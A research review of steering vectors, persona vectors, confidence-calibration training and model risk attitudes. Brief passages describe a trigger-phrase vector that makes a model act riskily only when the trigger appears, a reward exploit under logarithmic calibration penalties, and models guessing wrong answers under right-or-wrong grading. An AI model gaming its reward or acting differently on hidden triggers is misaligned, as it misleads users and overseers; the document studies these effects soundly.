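Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a close connection between steering and fine-tuning. They trained Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either risky or safe options, using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights. An adapter in one layer worked as well as adapters in every layer.

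The researchers then examined what a single-layer adapter added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training question and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along the same direction, so the adapter worked roughly like a steering vector. For the model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with this direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

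They also trained a steering vector directly, without an adapter. With this vector, the model described its own attitude to risk at least as accurately as the fine-tuned model did. This may explain why training on narrow choices can change a model's description of itself, since the choices and the description could both depend on a general representation of risk that the model already had.

A constant push towards safety sounds more like a rule to prefer the safe option than a CARA utility function, which accepts good gambles. But later layers can turn a constant push into behaviour that depends on the situation. Wang and colleagues trained another vector that made the model choose riskily only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, even though they added the same vector every time. A single vector might therefore produce sensible choices at different stakes, but their tests of the model's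 choices and self-descriptions did not cover this possibility or the vector's effect on the model's ability.

### Persona vectors, during and after training

In 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced persona vectors, which they build from just a written description of a trait. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) explains that a language model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions. The researchers apply each pair to many questions and average the differences in activations. The original work covered traits such as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user) and hallucination (a tendency to make things up).

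A developer can reduce an unwanted trait after training by subtracting such a vector whenever the model runs. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector supplies the trait during fine-tuning, so the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the model has less of the trait once the vector is removed.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two uses while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93% but risked making it more willing to invent things. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level:

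| Method | Strength needed | Accuracy on new facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering after training | 2.0 | 37% | Fell substantially |
| Steering during training | 1.25 | 79% | Largely unchanged |

The model might have done worse on new facts partly because it was reluctant to state them, since the vector was meant to stop it from saying things it wasn't sure of. But the fall on MMLU suggests wider damage. So the timing of the intervention mattered a great deal, even though the trait ended at the same level.

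However, steering during training may control the trait less completely. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%. At each steering strength they tried, MMLU scores stayed within a range of 2.1 percentage points. But even at the highest strength, hallucination stayed at or above 70% in all three models, and sycophancy ranged from 28% to 76%. They steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which may explain part of the difference.

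*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering towards an unrelated trait can also change how readily a model refuses requests. But *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) traced this effect to a part of the vector that researchers can separate and remove.

### What a steered model says and what it does

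Economic games let researchers compare a model's explanations with its choices. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made an altruism vector from Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. They then steered the model in six games. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give another player, it gave an average of $15 without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3.

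Steering away from altruism worked less well. At strengths below −2, the model became more generous again in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction, so a designer can't assume that reversing a vector will produce the opposite trait.

In another game, the model had to compensate a player for an earlier loss of 100 dollars. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, the model's altruism rating from another language model tripled, but its payment rose by only half. In a game about trusting a player who had previously betrayed the model, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving, but it sent less money. It often explained that a small sum, around 30 dollars, would rebuild trust without unnecessary risk. The vector seems to have made the model more cautious as well as more forgiving in tone, which someone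 reading only the explanations would have missed.

Sun and Zhang also made separate vectors for what the model expected other players to do. These changed its predictions about those players more than the vectors for its own behaviour did. The separation was partial, but it suggests that researchers may be able to adjust a model's preferences and its beliefs about others with different vectors.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports good transfer between games. A vector from the Dictator Game raised a model's average investment in a Trust Game from 16.4% of its money to 43.2%, and reversing the vector lowered it to 2.8%. Answers to unrelated numerical questions barely changed, so the vector wasn't simply producing larger numbers. However, the amount invested depends on generosity, expectations of the other player and risk attitude, so it does not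 show which of these changed.

Sun and Zhang measured traits and choices rather than general ability, but they saw the model deteriorate at high steering strengths. Its choices stopped matching its reasoning, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

### Steering confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two directions in a model's activations, one that predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly and one that predicted the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so they were almost at right angles.

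On MMLU questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 49% without steering, 19% at a steering strength of −0.75 and 88% at 0.75. A steering vector made only from maths problems also changed confidence on general-knowledge and trivia questions, with large effects in Llama and Mistral and much smaller ones in Qwen.

In these tests, the model rated its confidence without answering the question, so steering could not lower its accuracy. When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, stronger steering reduced its accuracy. In that setting, the directions for confidence and accuracy were partly opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. The angle between two directions can therefore change with the prompt, so a measurement in one setting may not hold in another.

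Miao and Ungar avoided the problem by using separate runs. The model first answers without steering, and they use its activations to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. In a second run, they steer the model's stated confidence towards that estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven without changing the answers. The independence comes from the structure of the system, as it does in Agent57, which has separate networks for task value and curiosity value.

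Changing a model's confidence can also change its caution. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. They made a vector by contrasting 25 questions on which the model was confident with 25 on which it was not. The model answered all 50 correctly, so the vector did not simply separate questions it got right from questions it got wrong.

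Steering the model towards confidence made it abstain less, and steering it away made it abstain more. In a statistical analysis, most of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence rather than in its rule for when to answer. Caution was still tied to the test score, though, because every question had a correct answer, so a model that abstained more gave up chances to be right even if its knowledge hadn't changed.

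### Steering exploration

There is less evidence on exploration. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) studied how models move between clusters of related ideas. A steering vector could make them switch clusters more often, but the effect varied by model and layer, and steering towards fewer switches worked less consistently. The vector targets switching specifically, so using it is closer to tuning exploration than raising the temperature is, although more switching is useful only if the model switches at the right time.

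*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) uses steering to widen a model's search during reinforcement learning. The method groups past attempts at problems and makes a vector for each group, pointing from incorrect attempts towards correct ones. The model then generates some new attempts with different vectors applied and others with none. Because the vectors come from the difference between correct and incorrect attempts, they mix exploration with competence. The method would therefore be a poor test of whether curiosity and ability are separate, though it may be a good way to train a model.

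### Uneven effects and lost ability

An average effect can hide a lot of variation between questions. Suppose a vector meant to increase risk-taking raises the chance of a risky choice by 30 percentage points on 70 questions and lowers it by 20 points on another 30. The average chance rises by 15 points, even though the vector reduces risk-taking on 30% of the questions.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of variation in two older chat models. A substantial share of inputs were anti-steerable, meaning the vector pushed behaviour the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that reviews this work, notes that the problem came partly from the models' preference for particular answer labels, such as A over B. Effects were also weaker when the prompt contained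 extra instructions for or against the behaviour.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) later found similar problems in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which tested seven kinds of prompts for making vectors. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the pairs of examples used to make a vector differed in a consistent direction. Developers can check for this consistency before relying on a vector. A trait like caution may not have one consistent direction because it has several possible causes.

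Another worry is that any sufficiently large push might change behaviour. Raj compared real vectors with random ones and with vectors from examples with shuffled labels. The real vectors changed the probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points on average, and the others had almost no effect. But *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports mixed results for vectors that make a model perform a particular task. Only the right vector worked well in Llama, but three comparison vectors worked at least as well in Qwen.

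Strong steering also damages text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered the sentiment, topic and style of summaries written by 13 models. At strengths above about 2, the summaries first included invented facts that suited the intended trait, then became repetitive. Larger models' summaries degraded less. Prompt instructions did little harm to the summaries, and in the larger models, prompting controlled the text about as well as steering did.

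Raj's main experiment measured how strongly a developer can steer a model without losing more than a fixed amount of ability. For each combination of model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept estimated losses on three exams within the limit, then tested it on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable strength. Of the other 24, only nine still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did both. Small samples may have caused some of the failures at the stricter limit, because Raj assumed a loss was too large unless the data could rule that out.

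Even at the settings chosen under the three-point limit, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on average on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that Raj had not used to choose the strength. Each test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average suggests that competence shouldn't be judged by one kind of exam. Steering also had uneven effects on open-ended replies. It changed sycophancy in the intended direction, but pushing either towards or away from hallucination slightly increased hallucination.

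### Trait directions in the weights

Researchers can also treat a trait as a direction in a model's weights. Sun, Baek and Kim did this in *Personality Vector* by subtracting a model's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning on a trait. *Persona Cartography* (2026) develops the idea with low-rank adapters. If W stands for the original weights and ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ for the changes made by two adapters, a user can set two traits with the numbers a and b:

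W′ = W + aΔW₁ + bΔW₂

The researchers trained adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits in six models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. One of these traits, openness, includes curiosity in people. Each adapter mostly changed the trait it was trained for. Multiplying an adapter by a larger number generally strengthened its effect, and multiplying it by a negative number reversed the effect. When the researchers combined adapters for openness and neuroticism in Llama-3.1-8B, they could set the two traits fairly independently.

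*Persona Cartography* reports that applying five adapters to Llama-3.1-8B was likely to cause little loss of ability, as measured by MMLU, up to a combined multiplier of about 2. Losses became much more likely beyond that, though larger models seemed to tolerate higher multipliers. The researchers measured traits with questionnaires and ratings of the models' writing, so a higher openness score does not show that a model explores more when it has something to learn.

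The researchers also trained a control adapter meant to leave all five traits unchanged, but it still affected how often Llama apologized after a user wrongly corrected it. The change was almost as large as the one from the adapter for greater agreeableness, so some of an adapter's effects may come from the training procedure rather than the trait it targets.

The same problem may affect caution. The researchers used a large set of conversations to identify four traits, including initiative and epistemic caution, that might describe the model's behaviour better than human personality categories do. They trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it, and both adapters made the model less cautious.

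## Training confidence without changing accuracy

Confidence should be easier to train than risk attitude, because a developer with an answer key can check it. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of many answers, about 80% of them should be right. Several teams have built this check into training and tested whether a model can learn to state its confidence accurately without getting worse at answering the questions.

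### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on five questions and gets four right, and states 60% on another five and gets two right. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, so its ECE is 0.15.

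The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The model in the example has a Brier score of 0.225. Lower is better on both measures.

Suppose another model also gets six of the ten right but states 60% every time. Its ECE is zero, even though its stated confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. Researchers often add a third measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.71 and the second 0.5, which is no better than chance.

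This problem also occurs in real experiments. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before answering. One version reached an ECE of 0.023, which looks excellent, but its AUROC was only 0.51.

### What a model computes, says and does

A model's internal probability, its stated confidence and its decision to answer may not match. On a multiple-choice question, the model might give option B a probability of 60% but write "95%" when a user asks how sure it is. If the exam allows it to skip questions, it might answer or skip this one regardless of either number. Training can change one of the three without changing the others.

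Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, changes both the model's stated confidence and its internal probabilities. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three open models before and after instruction tuning on three multiple-choice tests. Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons. On a test of school science, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. The internal probabilities also became more concentrated on one option, and their calibration got worse every time.

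Stated confidence became better calibrated in six of the nine comparisons, mostly because the untuned models had been underconfident. On school science, Llama's stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%, which is closer to its accuracy of 82%, so its ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.085. On MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, its stated confidence rose by about as much, but its accuracy rose only from 64% to 68%, so its confidence overshot its accuracy and its ECE rose. Instruction tuning seems to raise confidence by an amount that has little to do with how much the model knows.

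### When a model should answer

The decision to answer depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a quiz gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3, and at 0.9 it is 9.

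The rule assumes a risk-neutral model. With a penalty of 3 points, a risk-averse model with a CARA coefficient of 0.5 per point should answer only when it is about 90% sure, instead of 75%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the rule to argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Most exams don't deduct points for wrong answers, so t is zero and a guess with any chance of being right is worthwhile. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the rest has a 10% chance of being right. A model that admits it doesn't know the rest scores 60, while one that guesses scores 64 on average and makes 36 false statements. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first would still score 60 and the second would score −44.

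Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question. A model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right could then do best at every threshold by answering only when that chance exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is unstated, no single model can be best for everyone unless it is always right. Under their proposal, a user could set the model's willingness to answer by choosing a number, without changing the model's knowledge.

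Their argument shows what a model should do to get a high score, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues also prove that part of it starts earlier, in pretraining. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because nothing in the text lets it work them out. Later training could teach the model to withhold these answers, but right-or-wrong grading gives developers little reason to do so.

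### A reward for accurate confidence

The rewards in reinforcement learning often have the same flaw as the exams. A model usually gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however sure it was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write its confidence, q, after its answer, and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

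| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.40 if it states 100% confidence, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.49 if it states 70%. In general, the model maximizes its average reward by stating the true chance p that its answer is right, which earns p². Because p² grows with p, the model also earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right, so in theory the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

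This depends on the penalty having a limit. Another standard penalty, the logarithmic one, is also lowest on average when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, but it can grow without bound. An answer with an even chance of being right would then earn at best 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the exploit that the Brier penalty prevents.

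Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six other tests, covering trivia, science, common sense and maths:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
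|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The figures for the right-or-wrong reward match what we would expect from a model that always says it is 100% sure. Such a model would be overconfident by 37 points at 63% accuracy and by 46 points at 53.9%, and its AUROC would be 0.50, which is what the researchers measured on both sets of tests. Adding the calibration term fixed most of this on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

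Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing that analysis.

RLCR trains the model to state its confidence but not to decide when to answer. The model gains nothing by declining to answer, because a calibrated answer earns at least zero on average. But a user can set a threshold and ignore any answer whose stated confidence falls below it. If the stated confidence is well calibrated, the user can make the system more or less cautious by changing the threshold, without further training.

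### One network or two

Later experiments disagree about whether this kind of training costs accuracy.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports no loss of accuracy. The reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. This is the same as RLCR's reward, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². On factual questions, training cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy went from 0.345 to 0.358. On five separate tests, the share of wrong answers given with a stated confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

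Guo and colleagues also tried fine-tuning models to imitate examples with suitable confidence levels. This reduced overconfidence too, but the share of exactly right answers fell from 24.5% to between 21% and 22%, whereas it rose to 27.4% with the reward. Training with the reward barely changed the geometry of the model's activations at the point where it writes its confidence, and it changed the output probabilities mainly for the digits of the confidence score. This suggests that the pretrained model already roughly represented whether its answers were wrong, and that training taught it to express this as a number.

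Guo and colleagues' comparison of the trained and untrained models doesn't show whether the confidence term held accuracy back, because their reward also favored right answers. A model trained only to be right might have improved by more than 1.3 points. A steady average can also hide losses. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical questions and checked its answers on four unrelated tests. Accuracy rose by 0.05 points because 3.61% of the answers went from wrong to right while 3.56% went from right to wrong.

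Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, made the missing comparison and found a large cost. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 maths problems. One copy had only the right-or-wrong reward. Another had RLCR, and a third had DCPO, which applies the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. For the first copy, the researchers added a companion, a small separate network that reads the model's activations and predicts whether the answer is right. They call this method CoCal. The table shows averages over five maths tests:

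| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a companion | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.90 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.83 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.86 |

RLCR's loss of 9.9 points was uneven. It lost less than half a point on MATH500, where the model was already right 86% of the time, but 15 points on the 2024 AIME and 22 on the 2023 AMC, another school competition. These competition sets have only 30 to 45 questions each, although the researchers sampled ten answers to every question.

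Finlay and colleagues got a more reassuring result with the same reward on the subject they trained on, numerical maths problems. Their RLCR models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, both scored within a point of those trained with the right-or-wrong reward. But on GPQA, the harder science exam, the larger RLCR model scored 42.8%, compared with 59.9% for its right-or-wrong counterpart. The maths results alone would not have revealed this 17-point loss.

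Difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem and fails every time. With a right-or-wrong reward, all eight attempts earn zero, so GRPO doesn't update the model. With RLCR, a failed attempt that states 10% confidence earns −0.01 and one that states 90% earns −0.81. Training then raises the probability of every token in the less confident attempt, including its faulty reasoning. This would seldom happen on easy problems. DCPO doesn't apply the confidence reward to the reasoning, and it lost about half as much accuracy as RLCR, which fits this account. It still lost five points, so using the same weights to solve problems and state confidence probably causes some interference too. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

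The length of training may matter as well. In Ni and colleagues' runs, accuracy under both RLCR and DCPO declined as confidence estimates improved, so researchers who stop training at different points will report different losses in accuracy. Each team also ran its own version of its rivals' methods.

These results are consistent with the proof that RLCR rewards accuracy and calibration together, because the proof describes the best possible policy, which a network in training may not reach. Agent57 had the same problem with curiosity, and separate networks solved it there too.

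The companion leaves accuracy unchanged because its training doesn't alter the model. It adds only about 0.2 milliseconds to an answer that takes 0.37 seconds to generate. But it doesn't change the model's own stated confidence. When the researchers asked the model for a number, its stated confidence still averaged about 97%, though it was right about 60% of the time. A company could use the companion to flag doubtful answers, and the combined system would then be well calibrated. Damani and colleagues' result on HotpotQA is stronger evidence that a model's own confidence can change while its ability stays the same.

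Improving calibration without losing accuracy still seems hard. *RL-ARC* (2026), a method from October, trains on confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. It aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy, so it still allows for some loss.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model that reasons at length can state its confidence before or after reasoning, and the right number may differ. Beforehand, it can only estimate how often it solves problems of this kind, but afterwards it can judge the particular answer it has written.

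Finlay and colleagues trained a model to give both estimates. If it solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for its early estimate is 75% on all eight. The target for its later estimate is 100% on the six successes and 0% on the two failures. This method, CALIBER, gave the smaller model an ECE of 0.028 on maths, compared with 0.059 for the best method with a single estimate. The smaller model's accuracy was 78.0%, which was 0.9 points lower than with training on the right-or-wrong reward. For the larger model, the gap was 1.6 points.

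The early confidence estimate is useful for deciding whether to attempt a problem or send it to a stronger model. The change between the early and later estimates shows whether the model learned anything about its chances by reasoning. On subjects outside its training, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong. Both changes are in the right direction, but they are small for a model that has just finished working through the problem.

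The two confidence rewards also interfered with each other. When Finlay and colleagues trained both from the start, the early estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. The early target is the same for every attempt at a problem, so the reward for the early estimate varied little within a group of attempts, and the other rewards outweighed it. The researchers had to train the early estimate first.

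Guo and colleagues tried something between the two. They trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, with the largest penalty for wrong answers that lacked the marker. Accuracy on six tests rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably because the model learned to give its final answer in the required form rather than because it gained knowledge. It used that form only 59% of the time before training and nearly always afterward. Among answers in that form, accuracy was roughly 30% before training and 29% after. Failures did become easier to spot, because the marker appeared in 59% of wrong answers after training, up from 38%.

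### Calibration on new subjects

Calibration usually gets worse when the subject changes, though training still leaves the model better calibrated than it was. The table compares ECE on the subject used for training with the average on other subjects:

| Method and training subject | ECE on that subject | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.03 | 0.21 |
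| RLCR, maths (Damani and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| RLCR, maths (Ni and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Companion, maths (Ni and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

RLCR also made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On the six tests outside HotpotQA, its AUROC rose from 0.54 before training to 0.68. Learning to state lower confidence everywhere could produce some of the calibration gain, because it would help on any subject the model finds hard, but it would not explain the higher AUROC.

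The companion's ECE held steady when Ni and colleagues moved from maths to factual questions, but its AUROC, which measures how well it picks out wrong answers, fell from 0.90 to 0.73 in the better version. A similar companion that learned only from the finished model's answers had an ECE of 0.18 on factual questions. Ni and colleagues think learning from the whole course of training helps because a model makes more varied mistakes early on.

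In CALIBER, calibration depended heavily on the new subject. The larger model had an ECE of 0.025 on GPQA and 0.11 on TriviaQA, a trivia test, but 0.40 on SimpleQA, a collection of obscure facts. It got only 5% of the SimpleQA questions right, so its average confidence must have been about 45%. Users need calibrated confidence most on questions like these, which the model almost always gets wrong.

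Fine-tuning a model before confidence training can also lower its accuracy on other subjects. Damani and colleagues tried a version of RLCR for maths that began with fine-tuning on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. The resulting model had the best calibration of their models on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.18. But its accuracy on those subjects fell from the untrained model's 47.8% to 43.8%, while its maths score hardly changed.

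The language a model answers in can also change how much confidence it expresses. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o the same exam questions in five languages and asked it to express its certainty in words. It used strong expressions of certainty in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones, and it hedged 59% of its Japanese answers. Its accuracy ranged only from 76% to 81%. These patterns match how speakers of each language tend to talk, so part of the apparent confidence is a habit of phrasing. The differences still matter to users, because 18% of the strongly worded answers in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% in English.

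All of these tests used questions with short answers that a program or another model could mark. An agent that spends hours on a software project has to judge its chances of success at many points, often without finding out whether it was right. Guo and colleagues expect such work to need richer signals than a single score or marker. The experiments also measured accuracy and calibration, but not whether risk attitude or patience changed too.

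### Guessing in released models

Released models show how far guessing and knowledge can come apart in practice. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual questions on many subjects, on which a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and counts the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The middle columns here follow from the reported accuracy and guessing rate:

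| Model (2025) | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but Grok 4 gave about ten fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer correctly than either and gave the fewest wrong answers. A guessing rate should be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero.

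Guessing rates varied just as much in late 2026, from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) covers the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers the two from OpenAI. The firm's overall index combines several tests of ability, and its scale changed between September and October:

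| Model | Guessing rate | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% | 53 on the September index, level with GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 59 on the October index |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 58 on the October index |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% | 57 on the November index |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | Second in factual accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2 |

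Greater knowledge apparently doesn't make a model less likely to guess when it lacks the answer. Carbon and Opus 5.5 were one point apart in overall ability, yet Opus was more than four times as likely to guess in such cases. GPT-6.2 Astra had more factual knowledge than almost any other model and the highest guessing rate of the five.

Willingness to guess also seems to vary separately from competence across successive models from the same company. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Carbon improved on Argon in coding and knowledge work but guessed more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with its predecessor on the overall index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it hallucinated significantly less.

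The index isn't a perfectly separate measure of ability, because AA-Omniscience is one of its tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits part of Argon's gain to its lower rate of hallucination. The models also differ in much more than their willingness to guess. They show that very different combinations of knowledge and guessing can exist, but not that a developer can change one without changing the other.

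A model's guessing rate also doesn't show why it guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra may overestimate its chances of being right, or it may correctly estimate that they are poor and answer anyway because the question states no penalty for mistakes. Argon may be well calibrated, risk-averse or following a rule. Stating a penalty in each question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, and then varying it would help to distinguish these explanations, as in the earlier quiz example.

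## What released models show about risk attitude, ability and context

Released models differ in risk attitude as much as in their willingness to guess. In the most detailed comparison, Mikaelson and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tested nine models from eight companies. Their basic test was the token game, a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. They then varied the wording, the stakes, the setting and who received the winnings.

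The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a risk-neutral model that gambles rather than take a sure 9, but accepts a sure 10, gets a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5. In the token results below, 9.5 means risk-neutral and lower numbers mean more caution.

### Newer GPT models became more neutral and more stable

Mikaelson and colleagues also ran the token game on fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. It changed less steadily in the smaller models. The mid-sized line started at 7.23 and rose to 10.02 in the next generation, while the smallest fell from 8.97 to 7.06 before rising again. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk-neutral.

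Over the same generations, the models' answers generally varied less when the researchers repeated a prompt, swapped the order of the options or changed the answer format.

The researchers tested four current models more thoroughly, with 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 added sentences. One rewrite imitated a sports commentator. One added sentence said the day was Tuesday, and another said a financial adviser would review the model's answer. The table shows how many tokens the certainty equivalent moved. The middle column leaves out the most variable fifth of the rewrites.

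| Model | Repeats of the same prompt | Rewrites of the prompt | Offers shown together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 1.459 |

A lower number means a more stable model, so by the paper's own figures Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although it is described in the text as the most stable.

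### Did the models get better at arithmetic?

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that neutrality and stability rose together because newer models more often calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one. The result of that calculation doesn't depend on how the question is phrased. In support of this, older GPT models came closer to neutral when the prompt showed all the sure amounts together or asked for reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

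The older models' written reasoning suggests that they could calculate expected values and that their risk aversion was therefore not simply a lack of competence. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, mostly on realistic scenarios, and had two other language models classify the reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. For all but three of the models, at least 93% of these answers stated an expected value. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's lower-value choices, except in Zhipu AI's GLM family, where it explained up to 11%.

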